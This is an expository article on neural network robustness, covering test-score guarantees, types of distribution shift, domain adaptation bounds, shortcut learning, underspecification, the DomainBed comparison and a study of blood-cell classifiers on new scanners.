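# Neural network reliability under distribution shift and input perturbation

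## How a network is trained and what its test score assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the parameters come to encode a rule that works on the training examples. Nobody writes this rule down, and it may not be the one a person would have chosen. People use neural networks to sort photographs, read medical scans and generate text. Developers usually summarize a network's quality with a single number, its accuracy on examples held back from training.

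A network can have a high test score and still fail in use. Its inputs may come from a different source than its training examples did, which researchers call distribution shift. Even if the source stays the same, a small change to one input, called a perturbation, may flip the answer. Robustness means resistance to both. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define it as a model's capacity to keep its predictive performance stable when the input data vary. They add that assessing it in practice requires first specifying which changes count and how much lost accuracy is tolerable. Most of the controlled experiments use image classifiers, so the discussion starts with one.

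### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. This list is a vector, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier takes the vector as input and outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

A network turns its input into scores through a chain of simpler functions called layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier that contains most of the common kinds of layer. Its first layer is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, here 7 × 7 pixels, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. Sixty-four such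 grids, moving two pixels at a time, produce sixty-four maps of 112 × 112 numbers. A normalisation step then shifts and rescales each map to a standard average and spread. Next, an activation function, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without such a function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum (a linear map, in algebra), because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

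Next, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, shrinking the maps to 56 × 56. Sixteen blocks of three convolutions each follow. Each block adds its input x to the output of its convolutions, F(x), whereas an ordinary stack would output F(x) alone. Kaiming He and colleagues added this bypass because very deep networks without it had a higher error than shallower ones, even on their training images. Finally, the network averages each of its final maps to one number, and a linear layer computes a thousand weighted sums of these numbers, one score for each class.

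The vision transformer is an image classifier that replaces convolutions with attention. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 vectors. An attention layer updates each patch's vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches, and it computes the weights for each image by comparing the patches with one another. A convolution, by contrast, has fixed weights after training and combines only neighbouring pixels. The vision transformer has to learn most of the spatial relations between patches from data, and when trained on a mid-sized dataset it was a few percentage points less accurate than a ResNet of similar size.

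The list of classes need not be fixed in advance either. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model with one network for images and one for text. The two networks were trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, the user types in the class names, and each class's score is the similarity between its text vector and the image vector. This way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, built by He and colleagues, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Language models fit the same scheme, with the possible next pieces of text as the classes.

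Suppose a network gives an image the scores cat 4.1, dog 3.6 and truck −2.0. It answers cat, with a margin of 0.5. The margin here is the highest score minus the next highest, as in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) instead defines it as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a wrong answer has a negative margin. The two definitions agree for correct answers. The 2026 paper also distinguishes this margin from the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the answer. A wide score margin alone is no evidence that an answer is hard to change, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the answer to any image. One also has to know how quickly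 the scores change as the image changes.

### Training as averaging

Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual one begins with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving positive numbers that add up to one. The three scores above become about 62% for cat, 38% for dog and 0.1% for truck. The loss on the image is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class, which is 0.48 if the image shows a cat and 6.6 if it shows a truck. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, and even a correct answer produces an appreciable loss until the correct class scores well above the others.

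Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" means the expected loss over every input that might turn up, and training uses the average loss over the sample to estimate it. In practice, the computer takes a small batch of images, works out which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes over their training set.

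The formula contains only an average, so any feature of the images that lowers it is useful to the optimiser, whether the feature belongs to the object or only tends to appear beside it in the collected photographs. A low average on the training images is also weak evidence that the network will label new images correctly, because a program that memorised every training image with its label would score perfectly on them but could not label a new one.

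Using a network's test score to predict its accuracy on new images relies on the assumption that training examples, test examples and the inputs met in use are all independent draws from one probability distribution over pairs of image and label. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. One can picture the distribution as the entire process that produces a labelled picture, including what people choose to photograph, the cameras they own, which pictures a search engine returns, and which of those the labellers keep.

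Much of this literature uses two datasets, which differ in how closely they meet the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes a test set of 10,000 images, exactly 1,000 picked at random from each class, with the other 50,000 left for training. A random split of one collection meets the assumption about as closely as is possible in practice. ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which most researchers treat as the test set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers gathered and labelled new images for testing,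 following procedures like those used for the training images, so ImageNet meets the assumption less closely than CIFAR-10 does.

### What a test score guarantees

Take a finished network and 10,000 test images that played no part in building it. Each image is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with some unknown probability $\varepsilon$, the network's true error rate on the distribution. The share of errors among $n$ tosses scatters around $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of

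$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 95%, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.05 and the formula gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.0022$, or about 0.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends two standard deviations either way, from roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. Halving the width of this interval requires four times as many test images.

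The calculation relies on a large-sample approximation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states a theorem, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that gives a more cautious bound for any sample size. With 10,000 test images, the bound gives 95% confidence that the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1.4 percentage points. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that this guarantee holds for any model, training algorithm and training set, provided that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used.

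The relevance of the test score therefore depends on where the test images came from. The uncertainty of 0.2 points reflects only random variation in sampling from one source. Collecting a million more test images from that source would shrink the uncertainty without showing how accurate the network is on images from another source. A hospital that tests a scan reader on 10,000 of its own scans knows its accuracy there very precisely, but has no confidence interval for its accuracy at another hospital.

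Researchers have compared thousands of models on the same well-known test sets and kept the ones that did well, so the chosen models are not independent of the test images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) estimates how much this matters. If $k$ models are chosen without reference to the $n$ test images, the error in every test score is at most about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each choice can exploit earlier scores, the error can grow to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, these errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points.

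In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. One widely used CIFAR-10 network scored 95.9% on the old test set (confidence interval 95.5% to 96.3%) and 89.7% on the new one. Across all their models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

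Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop: sampling luck, over-tuning to the old test images, and a real difference between the old and new distributions. Sampling luck is far too small to explain it. Over-tuning should hurt recent models most, since they follow the longest period of tuning against the same images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, so the drop shrank as models improved. The remaining explanation is a difference in distribution, and Recht and colleagues think small choices in how labellers filtered the candidates made the new images slightly harder. This argument relies partly on elimination, and nobody can separate over-tuning from a changed distribution for any single model. Still, the team tried hard to hold the source constant,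 and the new score fell about six points outside the interval around the old one.

### The size of a change to one image

A norm measures how large a change to an image is. Two norms are commonly used. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number, regardless of how many others changed.

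Consider a grey image of only three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and three ways to alter it.

| Change to the three pixels | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04, 0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Which change is largest depends on the norm. The faint brightening of all three pixels is the largest in L2, while the single stronger dot is the largest in L-infinity. A limit of 0.04 in L-infinity allows the brightening but not the dot, and a limit of 0.06 in L2 allows the dot but not the brightening. A claim that a network withstands changes "up to size 0.05" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

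L2 sizes also depend on the number of pixels. If 0.01 is added to every number, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.01 for any image, but the L2 norm is 0.017 for the three-pixel image, 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Neither norm measures what people see. Sliding a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes many of its numbers, some by a lot, but nobody looking at it would notice.

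### Two separate questions

A test score of 95% leaves two questions open. They need different experiments, and it helps to keep them apart from the beginning.

The source of a network's inputs can change after training. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a network that learns traffic signs from photographs taken where it rarely snows and then has to recognize the same signs in a blizzard. The relevant measure is the share of all the snowy pictures it gets right. No individual photograph has been tampered with, and there is no original to compare it with. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, similarly distinguishes between new cases from the population used in training and cases from a new population. These are usually called in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases.

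A slight change to one input can change the network's answer even if the source of the data stays the same. Suppose a clinic photographs a mole and the network correctly classifies it as harmless. Adding noise too faint for a person to see, but chosen to mislead the network, changes the classification to malignant skin cancer. A norm measures the distance between the two photographs, and testing robustness to such noise means checking whether any change within that distance flips the answer. The original 95% test score does not show this, because the test set held only one version of each photograph.

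## Distribution shift and why learned rules stop working

A network that learned traffic signs from dry-weather photographs and then has to read them in a blizzard faces a new joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting an image x together with a label y. There are two ways to split this distribution into factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

P(x) describes how often each image appears, and P(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given image. P(y) describes how common each class is, and P(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. The usual name for a shift depends on which of these factors changes.

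| Type of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A car drives more at night, but a stop sign at night is still a stop sign |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | possibly $P(x)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, so the same scan gets a different label |

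Real changes often fit none of the three. For example, a network trained at one hospital may be used at another, which has a new scanner and a different mix of patients.

Suppose a smudge appears on 60% of the scans of sick patients and 20% of the scans of healthy ones, and 10% of patients are sick. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the smudge is sick with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%. At the second hospital, which uses the same scanner, half of the patients are sick, so a patient with the smudge is sick with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. This is label shift, because the class frequencies changed while the smudge rates within each class stayed the same, but it also changed P(y | x).

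If the new scanner is added and leaves a similar smudge on 40% of healthy patients' scans, the probability of sickness drops to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. P(x | y) has changed too, so corrections designed for label shift and for covariate shift both rest on false assumptions. "Concept shift" is correct by definition but not very helpful, since neither the disease nor the diagnostic standard changed. It seems better to treat the three names as assumptions about what stays fixed. The example depends on the smudge being ambiguous. If every image determined its label in the same way at both hospitals, P(y | x) would be 0 or 1 for every image, and the whole change would count as covariate shift.

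### Reweighting the training data

If covariate shift does hold, the old data can in principle stand in for the new. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training image by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]$$

Suppose a classifier has an error of 2% on day images and 20% on night images. Its training data is 90% day images, so its error on that distribution is 3.8%, but its users will give it an even mix, on which its error is 11%. Reweighting the old data gives the same 11%. Each image's weight is its type's share of the new mix divided by its share of the old one, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images. Using the same weights during training makes mistakes at night count for more.

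Suppose instead that a tenth of the new images show snow and the training data contains none. The weight for snow would be 0.1/0, which is undefined, and there would be no snowy image to apply it to. Collecting more images from the old source does not help, because the weighted average leaves out snow however large the sample is. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call the missing condition overlap. It requires that any input that can occur in the new setting had a nonzero probability in the old one. They also point out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

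The method degrades well before the training data and new data stop overlapping completely. If night images made up 0.1% of the training data, each would need a weight of 500, and in a set of 10,000 images, ten would carry half of the total weight. The problem is worse for photographs, because a new camera may slightly alter all 150,528 numbers in an image, so that no training image closely resembles a new one.

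### A bound on the error in a new domain

Researchers call each source of data a domain. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's error in a target domain T, given its error in the source domain S that supplied its training data. The bound does not need overlap. For a rule $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the learner could produce,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

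The first term is the source error, which a developer can estimate from a test set. The second is half the divergence between the domains, where

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h \ne h']\big|$$

Computing the divergence means finding the two rules in the family whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best joint rule, meaning the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the family achieves. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the theorem covers only two-class tasks. That paper gives the bound without the factor of one half, which makes it weaker if the divergence keeps its factor of two.

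The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. If h errs on a target image, then either h* errs there too or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on T. The definition of the divergence implies that this rate is at most their disagreement rate on S plus half the divergence. The rules can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on S is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

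The bound usually gives no information for neural networks. If some network in the family can tell old-scanner images from new-scanner images, a flexible family will also contain two networks that agree on every old image and disagree on every new one. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows an error of 100%. Nobody can estimate the joint error $\lambda$ without labels from the target domain, and a developer with plenty of those could measure the target error directly. Searching for the most divergent pair of networks is also intractable, and an incomplete search underestimates the divergence, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

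Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 papers with bounds of this general type, including several that use the Wasserstein distance between distributions. By their count, none of the papers computed its whole bound. They then computed four bounds on two deliberately easy tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays. For the digits, the source and target were different mixtures of the same two datasets. For the X-rays, the source was one whole dataset plus a fifth of a second, and the target was the rest of the second. Overlap therefore held in both tasks, and no importance weight exceeded about 11. On the digits, every bound on the error was initially above 100%.

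They got below 1 with a technique called PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average error of random networks near the trained one. The bound grows with the distance between these networks and a reference point chosen beforehand. Breitholtz and Johansson trained on part of the data for one epoch (one pass through it), used the result as the reference point, and evaluated the bound on the rest. The tightest version that needs no target labels used importance weights:

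$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho} R_T(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho} \hat{R}^{w}_S(h) + \beta_\infty\,\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m}$$

Here $\hat{R}^w_S$ is the weighted error on $m$ training images, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the distributions around the reference point and the trained network, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart these distributions are, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The largest weight, $\beta_\infty$, multiplies the sampling term, so a value of 11 has the same effect on that term as dividing the number of images by 11. This is real progress, but the experiment assumed perfectly known weights, and the guarantee covers an average over random networks, not the one network a hospital would install.

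The bound has been more influential as a guide to training. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes a method intended to shrink the divergence term. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify the domain from the first network's internal features, while the first network is trained to produce features that increase the discriminator's error. Features that hide the domain may also discard the information that separates the classes, which raises $\lambda$ because no rule based on those features then does well in both domains.

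### When the background predicts the label

Training can settle on a rule that fails elsewhere even when a better rule exists. The usual explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label less reliably outside the training data. For example, a task might have two equally common classes, cows and camels. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images (grass behind a cow, sand behind a camel), and the network can read the animal's shape correctly in 90% of them. A rule that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of these images, and one that uses only the shape is wrong on 10%. Training minimises average loss, so it favours the background. If the network is then used where the background matches the label only half of the time, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

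Combining the two cues does not make a network more accurate if their mistakes are independent and each cue gives only a yes or no. The cues conflict on 14% of the training images (9.5% where the background is right and 4.5% where the shape is), so the most accurate policy is to follow the background every time and use shape only to adjust confidence. Real networks do somewhat better than they would by following the background alone, because real cues vary in strength and a very clear shape can outweigh a doubtful background.

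The bound of Ben-David and colleagues ranks these two rules in the wrong order. When the family contains only these rules, half the divergence is 0.36, because they disagree on 14% of the training images and 50% of the new ones. The best joint rule is shape, which has an error of 0.10 on each set, so λ = 0.20. The bound is therefore 61% for the background rule and 66% for the shape rule, while their true errors on the new images are 50% and 10%. Source error is the only term that differs between the rules, and the background rule's is lower.

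The example also shows that the type of shift depends on which features a rule uses. For a person who always recognises the animal, this is covariate shift, because cows on sand have become more common but P(y | x) is unchanged. A network that relies only on the background faces concept shift, since the probability of "cow" given grass fell from 95% to 50%.

Medical images contain shortcuts that are harder to spot. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink, because doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink. But a classifier in a clinic would normally be used before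 anyone had marked the lesion.

Networks can learn a shortcut even when another cue is more accurate, because training tends to settle on whichever predictive feature is easiest to fit. This tendency is called simplicity bias. It arises partly because the gradient of the softmax loss shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. The gradient on that class's score has size one minus the class's softmax probability. With two classes, it starts at 0.5 on every image. Suppose the background suggests the correct class in 95% of images, and the network has learned to assign 0.95 to the class the background suggests. The gradient is then only 0.05 on those images. It is 0.95 on the other 5%, and only these images still give the network a strong signal to learn shape. If the background always matched the class, there would be no such images.

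Texture bias is a related preference for surface pattern over outline. A network with a strong texture bias would classify the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have this bias, and that increasing their reliance on shape improved robustness. Texture is not always a shortcut as defined here, since fur is part of the cat, but it becomes one when the conditions of use change the texture and leave the shape intact. Heavy noise or a switch from photographs to drawings would do this.

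### Equal scores, different rules

In the example, the network learned the background rule because it scored better. If the network could also read the shape correctly in 95% of images, the two rules would have equal test scores, and something arbitrary would decide which one it learned. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with equally good test scores. These networks may still behave differently after deployment.

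D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and other random choices in training. The networks performed almost identically on clean validation images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's rank on clean images poorly predicted its rank on corrupted ones, and every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Larger models pretrained on 300 million images were far more accurate (86.2% on clean images and 55.5% on pixelated ones), but their scores also varied more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

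Pairs of the ResNet-50 networks also disagreed on individual images, on average 16% of those in ImageNet and 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. ObjectNet's classes account for some of the difference, since the pairs disagreed on 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of the rest is unavoidable, because networks that are right only 26% of the time can give many different wrong answers.

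D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) did not explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical confidence on all four familiar cameras, so the standard test alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either, but their confidence clearly differed on the new camera.

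A similar pattern appeared in language models. Copies of BERT trained with different random seeds scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they could differ substantially in how much they relied on shortcuts such as gender stereotypes about professions.

These experiments show that a test score only partly determines how a network behaves under shift. They do less to explain why accuracy falls. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and the spread between seeds was 2.4 points, so even the best seed produced a network that failed badly. But changing the seed covers only a small part of what training could produce, and a very different procedure might find a rule with the same clean accuracy and a much smaller drop.

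### Learning from several sources

Comparing several datasets might help distinguish a shortcut from a lasting feature when one dataset cannot. In *Position*, which argues for causal methods, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) define robustness as stable performance across a set of environments, meaning distributions that differ in population, measurement or the process that generates the data. In their account, a feature that causes the label stays predictive when the environment changes, and a shortcut does not. They concede that observational data alone cannot, in general, show which features are causes and which are shortcuts. Training methods that use several environments look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across them.

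In the cows and camels example, suppose the training images come from two farms. Farm A supplies three quarters of them, and its backgrounds match the label 98% of the time. Farm B supplies the rest, and its backgrounds match the label 86% of the time. The overall match rate is still 95%.

| Rule | Error on farm A | Error on farm B | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
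| Shape | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training minimises the average, which favours the background. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest error over the groups $g$ instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

In practice, group DRO increases the weight of whichever group currently has the largest loss. Here it favours the shape rule, whose worst-group error is 10%, compared with 14% for the background rule. The result depends on the choice of groups. If the backgrounds matched 96% of the time at farm A and 92% at farm B, the background rule's worst-group error would be 8%, and group DRO would favour it instead. Grouping the images by whether their backgrounds match would give the background rule an error of 100% in the mismatched group, so group DRO would avoid it, but someone has to know about the shortcut to create those groups.

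Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) relies on a different comparison. It splits the network into a part φ that computes features and a linear classifier w on top, and requires the same w to be the best possible choice in every environment e:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

At farm A, grass favours "cow" by odds of 49 to 1, and at farm B by about 6 to 1. The best classifier based on background therefore differs between the farms, so the constraint excludes background. The odds for shape are 9 to 1 at both farms, so the constraint allows shape. In principle, the method also works when the match is 96% at one farm and 92% at the other, where group DRO fails. Solving the exact constraint is impractical for a deep network, so implementations replace it with a penalty. If the match were 95%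 at both farms, neither method would have a difference between them to use.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported gains from methods with this aim. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that the comparisons behind these gains were uneven. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets, each divided into domains. The PACS dataset, for example, shows seven kinds of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The task is to train on all domains except one and classify images from the one left out. They tested nine algorithms, including ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), gave each the same search over 20 settings, and repeated the whole study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

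In this problem, a developer also has to choose settings such as the learning rate without labelled images from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing these settings. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in the first version of their paper.

| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
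| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On PACS, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy, above the best published result the researchers cite (84.5%). They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning, and they say competing methods might improve with the same changes.

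In the seven-dataset average, most of the shortfall of IRM and group DRO comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% against 41.2% for ordinary training. The dataset most like the cow example is Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in a way that changes between domains. IRM scored 70.2% there and ordinary training 58.5% when settings were chosen on images from the test domain. When settings were chosen on the training domains, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%.

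That reversal seems the most informative result in the study. IRM could avoid the shortcut, but held-out images from the training domains contain the same shortcut, so choosing settings on those images favours the ones that exploit it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They reject comparisons of methods whose settings were chosen on the test domain, because labels from that domain would be missing in real use.

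Some later papers report that newer methods beat ordinary training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) claims better results on every real-image dataset in DomainBed, but with settings chosen on the test domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr, a method that aligns the spread of training gradients across domains. Fishr's 1.7-point lead over ordinary training is about as large as the difference between that 83.8% and the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ordinary training on PACS.

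The strength of the starting network also matters. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points over competing methods on three DomainBed datasets, but its baseline was weak, with ordinary training averaging only 62.2% on PACS. When the experimenters trained the whole ResNet-18 and held out the photographs, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They argue that there was little room for improvement because photographs are the easiest domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet. That is plausible, but a test on the sketches would have been more informative.

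Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated this comparison for models that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals. They trained 7,402 networks, chose all settings on the training domains, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. Their tables show larger gains on some tasks. The best method beat ordinary training by one point on sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%), but by five on recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, and by eight on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). However, different methods won on different tasks. The best one for kitchen actions scored below ordinary training on motor faults, so a developer with a new task would not have known which method to pick.

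Six years on, the DomainBed result still holds, with qualifications. Specialised methods can help, sometimes by a lot, but no method has an advantage that a developer could count on before seeing the new domain. Large pretrained models have raised scores but have not closed the gap. According to the 2025 survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, even the best fine-tuned models reach only around 60% on large shifts such as wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that some of the datasets pose a realistic problem, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

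### Blood cells on a new scanner

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, August 2026) comes close to that suggestion and to the hard case of a new scanner with a different patient mix. Sharma and Tapadiva tested 15 encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. Some were pretrained on images of blood cells, some on tissue samples and some on everyday photographs. Sharma and Tapadiva kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features to sort white blood cells into five types. The training images came from Acevedo, a dataset of 10,298 cells photographed with one type of scanner. They then tested the classifiers without adjustment on three other datasets: Matek and MLL23, from two other scanners, and Raabin, from a smartphone and a microscope.

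They measured performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for a cell type combines the share of that type's cells that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's answers for that type that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The best possible score is 1. The table shows six of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Acevedo (same source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
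|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | General | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.304 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Image-text pairs | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out Acevedo images, and none exceeded 0.704 on the other datasets. The abstract reports drops of 34–72%, but entries in the full table imply drops from about 29% (RedDino on MLL23) to 75% (a small DINOv2 model on Raabin). The in-domain scores were also too close to identify the best encoder. DinoBloom-L came first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, 0.15 behind RedDino (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.17). When Sharma and Tapadiva used each of the four datasets in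 turn as the training source, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of the 12 pairings.

On MLL23, the classifier built on DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and labelled 57% of them neutrophils, the most common white cell in normal blood. The classifiers' confidence scores also became unreliable. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.004 on the source to 0.35 on the targets, averaged over all the encoders. A standard correction, which rescales the scores by one constant, reduced the error only to 0.32 when fitted on Acevedo images, but to 0.09 when fitted on 32 labelled images from the target dataset.

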